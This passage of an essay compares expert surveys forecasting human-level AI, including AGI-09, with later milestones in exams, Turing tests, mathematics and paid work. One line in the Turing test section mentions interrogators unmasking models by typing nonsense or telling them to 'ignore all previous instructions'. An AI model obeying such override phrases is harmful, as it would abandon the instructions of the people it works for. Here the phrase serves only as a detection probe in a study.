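|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | Surpassing human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |
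| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 | AGI, however the respondent defines it | Nearly half before 2030, nearly 90% before 2100 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI attendees, 2012 | 72 | Doing most human professions as well as a typical person | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | 29 | Same | 10% by 2024, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 |

The last two rows are the best available measure of the selection effect, because both groups answered the same question. The most-cited authors' median was ten years later than the AGI attendees'. Adding ten years to AGI-09's Turing test date would move it from 2040 to 2050, a smaller change than the gap between Goertzel's community and the Dartmouth voters might suggest. AGI attendees also lowered the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's own survey, which was 2040 for all 170 respondents, while the other three groups had medians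 of 2048 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the AGI attendees were the largest group and the most eager to reply.

Ten years may be an underestimate, since only 29 of the hundred top authors replied, and people who think the question is confused tend not to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, invited as a member of another group, refused and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails pressing 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and the two top authors among them expected human-level machines earlier than their group's median. That is mildly reassuring, but these three can't be taken to represent the 25 who still didn't reply.

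AI@50 is the outlier, probably more because of the wording of its question than because of its audience. The voters were probably more expert than *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* guessed, since Müller, who took part, describes prominent AI researchers, graduate students with US defence funding and a few theoreticians. They had to say when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", which is a very high bar. On the same day, the organisers also asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough for a machine to simulate human thought. This time 49% of 89 voters chose fifty years or sooner, and the share answering "never" fell from 41% to 21%. The two questions are not equivalent, but they are close enough to show that the famous 82% depended heavily on the wording.

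In 2010 Goertzel and colleagues claimed that their results broadly agreed with both AI@50 and Klein's poll. They did agree with Klein's poll, but not with AI@50, where fewer than one in five voters on the question they cited expected success by 2056. Goertzel and colleagues also concluded that belief in AGI "just around the corner" was no longer a fringe view, which a poll of 21 people at an AGI conference could not show. Müller and Bostrom's survey provides better evidence for a similar conclusion, since half of the top authors who gave a date saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2050.

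The surveys are also less independent than the seven rows suggest. Goertzel helped run two of them, and Klein, his company's president, ran a third. Bostrom helped run the surveys that produced three of the other rows. Some people at the 2011 Oxford conference had also been at AGI-09. Sandberg, posting as Anders3 in 2011, wrote that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". When overlapping groups give similar dates, the second survey adds much less evidence than a fresh sample would.

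### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when it was made. Experts and non-experts produced much the same spread of dates, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed. The data did not support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

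Counting from March 2009, 15 to 25 years ahead means 2024 to 2034. The third-grade median of 2030 falls inside that window, as would many of the Turing test guesses in the 2020s. The other medians are 31 to 36 years ahead. As a group, the respondents were more cautious than the usual forecaster, despite the selection for optimism.

The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds. No human-level AI existed in 2012, so every forecast that had come due by then had failed, and a forecast of twenty years will eventually be right if people keep making it. The comparison between experts and non-experts matters more for AGI-09, because Goertzel and colleagues asked readers to take the 21 respondents seriously for their "relevant expertise". If expertise made no visible difference to sixty years of forecasts, the respondents' knowledge of AI gave little reason to prefer their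 forecast of 2040 to an interested outsider's guess.

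## How do the survey's answers compare with what AI has done since?

AI has probably reached three of the survey's four milestones, each years before the median date. The number of years depends on which test is used, because the respondents did not all have the same one in mind.

### Third-grade ability

The median respondent expected AI to solve problems as well as a third grader by 2030. AI Impacts describes this milestone as passing an online third-grade test, so school exams are a natural measure. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its program Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York State's eighth-grade science exam. A third grader also has to do arithmetic and write sentences, so this result doesn't by itself show that AI reached the milestone eleven years early.

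In 2021 OpenAI tested an AI system's arithmetic with grade-school word problems. The system solved 55% of a sample on which a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 solved 92% of such problems and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance test. GPT-4 could also read and write well, so 2023 is a reasonable date for the milestone, seven years before the survey's median answer.

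Machines passed the exams through better language processing, as one respondent had foreseen, but passing them doesn't show whether the machines have a third grader's intelligence. Anyone who had in mind a child's common sense, rather than schoolwork, could still say in 2026 that AI falls short.

### The Turing test

The survey's median date for AI passing the Turing test was 2040. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a language model had passed a five-minute version.

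In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked which one was the person. Interrogators who couldn't tell the two apart should pick the machine about half the time. The 284 participants were psychology undergraduates in San Diego and workers recruited online. They took turns as the interrogator and as the person being questioned, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they were not just guessing.

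Both models needed detailed instructions telling them to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, they won 36% and 38% of their games. This supports the respondents who said in 2009 that the test rewards a machine for hiding its abilities. Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they chose a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something. One respondent had seen no good reason to pay for such a disguise, but it took only about a page of instructions.

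The survey's organisers, however, meant an hour-long test. The closest published experiment with a modern model used fifteen-minute games. Jones and Bergen (2026) added it to their original results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, and LLaMa won 56%.

The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa had the same instructions in both experiments, and its win rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but if the trend is real, an hour might be enough for interrogators to identify LLaMa as a machine. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work.

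*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit, and interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. This is weak evidence about the best current systems. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and it was instructed to answer in formal language and at most two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy character that worked for Jones and Bergen. Most games ended within fifteen minutes, so the lack of a time limit probably didn't cause its failure.

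Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game that Alan Turing proposed as the benchmark, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. Temtsin and colleagues read Turing's rule to mean that a machine passes if interrogators are right no more often against it than in this game. In the fifteen-minute experiment, interrogators were right 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and set-ups, but it suggests that recent models would do about as well on the stricter benchmark as on the usual one.

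AI therefore passed the short test fifteen years before the median forecast. No AI has been shown to pass the hour-long test, or the version with expert judges that one respondent described in his blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them, which gives some reason to doubt that expert judges would catch the machine quickly. But interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, and experts would know to try that.

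### Nobel-quality science

The respondents' median date for Nobel-quality science was 2045. The best evidence comes from mathematics, although it has no Nobel Prize. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 has not yet been independently scrutinized, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That month OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a version of the proof that a computer had checked line by line. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

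A mathematician who had proved either of the last two results would be a candidate for the highest prizes in mathematics. If that is the standard, AI met it in 2026, nineteen years before the survey's median estimate.

In all of these cases, though, a person had already written down the statement to be proved. This is no objection within mathematics, where people win the greatest honours for settling others' conjectures. It matters more in physics, chemistry and medicine, where a Nobel Prize often goes to someone who saw that a question was worth asking or that an odd measurement meant something. Running an experiment also takes longer than checking a proof, so a model can't try thousands of answers and keep the one that works.

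AI has come closest to a Nobel Prize with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize. AlphaFold made the predictions, but people had chosen the problem and designed the program solely to solve it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) provides direct evidence that current models are weaker at the other parts of research. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A scientist with those habits could still prove a great theorem but would be unlikely to open up a new field. So AI has met the milestone for mathematics, but the milestone remains open for laboratory science.

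### Superhuman intelligence

The last milestone also had a median of 2045, and AI has not reached it. Todd notes that AI is arguably already past the human level in mathematics, but the milestone was surpassing humans in general, and AI's performance in paid work is a better guide to that.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. That is very fast progress, but these agents still fall short of an ordinary professional on most projects, which a superhuman worker would not. Epoch AI tested six models, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2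 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more.

The table gives the dates and a count of the respondents, out of 21, whose best guess for each milestone fell in the 2020s.

| Milestone | Median | Reached | Gap | Best guesses in the 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade ability | 2030 | 2023 | 7 years early | 8 |
| Turing test | 2040 | 2025 for five minutes; an hour untested | 15 years early | 9 |
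| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 2026, in mathematics | 19 years early | 7 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | Not yet | Open | 5 |

The first two counts come from the respondent's blog post, the third from Nader Elhefnawy's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* and the fourth from destinyland. These readings of the chart don't fully agree, so any count could be off by one or two. For the three milestones that AI has reached, 24 of 63 best guesses (38%) fell in the right decade, and most of the others were too late.

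The respondents also gave probabilities, and these look better than their best guesses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 20% in 2025. The same calculation gives 22% for third-grade ability by 2023 and just under 20% for Nobel-quality science by 2026. The typical respondent therefore gave each milestone about a one-in-five chance of coming as early as it did. Events with those odds are not shocking, and these three are not independent, since they all resulted from the same advance in language models.

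AI reached the milestones in the order of the survey's median forecasts, with third grade first and Nobel-quality science last. But if the Turing test must last an hour, the great theorems came before it, as several respondents had thought they might.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Huang and Brockman made their claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before the last of these proofs. Brockman said people might look back on the period as the time when AGI was created. On 10 September the AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

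Astra did best on problems with definite answers. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored lower on long practical tasks, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score is not proof of AGI.

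Many of the older proposed tests involve tasks that nobody had tried with Astra. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Robot Student Test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models. It also listed a test by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They set ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

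The AGI Society's best point is that one system shouldn't be credited with abilities spread over several. For example, a more capable internal model, not Astra, generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. The same objection applies to the survey's milestones, since GPT-4 solved the children's arithmetic, GPT-4.5 passed for a person, and other models proved the theorems. A single 2026 model could very likely do the first two, but nobody has shown one system meeting all three.

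### The route

The respondents were less successful at predicting how progress would happen. Most favoured integrative designs, and at most a few backed neural networks. The systems that reached the milestones are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and then improved by rewarding good answers.

Defenders of the integrative view can point out that today's agents combine several components, but in a 2026 agent one trained network supplies nearly all of the intelligence. The majority in 2009 had in mind several AI methods that would each supply part of a mind. Todd lists the software built around a model, which lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, as one of four sources of recent progress. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, but the second set-up used the same network and added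 no other kind of intelligence. Goertzel, who still doesn't expect language models to reach AGI by themselves, could say that the missing parts explain why the agents fail at so much ordinary work. The rise from 2.5% to 41% on the Remote Labor Index within thirteen months makes that harder to argue, unless the gains stop.

The amount of money going into AI has been another surprise. The respondents thought that $100 billion a year would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. This borrowing alone is more than three times the sum in the survey. Most of it pays for data centres and chips rather than the research that the questionnaire described, but computing power turned out to be much of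 what that research needed.

The respondents may still have been right about 2009. One of them argued in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that AGI would be built on tools "developed from previous tools", and that even a crash project would have to wait for them. The network design behind today's language models wasn't published until 2017, and the chips available in 2009 were far weaker than those used to train these models. Someone would also have had to choose projects for a fund of $100 billion a year, and very few people at AGI-09 would have chosen neural networks. Much of the money could easily have gone to designs that didn't work, but some would have bought faster chips and paid people to try unfashionable ideas. The respondents may have given too little weight to those benefits.

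The respondent who blogged expected a few billion dollars to be enough, and thought the right people could manage with well under $500 million. Nobody ran his competition between many small teams, so his forecast is untested. The companies behind AI's progress since then have spent far more than he thought necessary.

### How later forecasts moved

Later surveys of machine-learning researchers were larger than the AGI-09 survey and drew on the mainstream of the field. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is closer to AGI-09's superhuman milestone than to its Turing test. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2058, and it found no significant change in 2019. But when people who had answered in 2016 were asked again, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, despite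 three years of rapid progress.

A table by AI Impacts gives 2060 as the date for human-level AI in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. The date came forward by thirteen years in a single year, after barely moving in the previous six. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Part of the change may come from the sample, because the 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents and drew on more conferences. Even so, its date was within two years of 2045, the median given fourteen years earlier at AGI-09 by a group the profession would have considered eccentric.

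Since then AI has mostly advanced faster than forecast. Todd scored predictions from the previous eighteen months, including those of LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting) and members of the public who regularly make forecasts about AI. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person three hours, but it could already do so in April. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

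These are mainly forecasts of benchmark scores, and Todd chose which ones to score. People did better at predicting effects on the wider economy, since most expected little change in GDP or employment by now and there has been little. In Epoch AI's results, too, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on its index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on real work, so a forecast can be right about either benchmarks or real work and quite wrong about the other.

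The most striking miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI did it in less than two years. The 21 people at AGI-09 had given 2045 for Nobel-quality science, a broader target, when the best programs could not yet do a third grader's homework. Their estimate was nineteen years too late, compared with about twenty-eight for the 2024 researchers, who had seen GPT-4.
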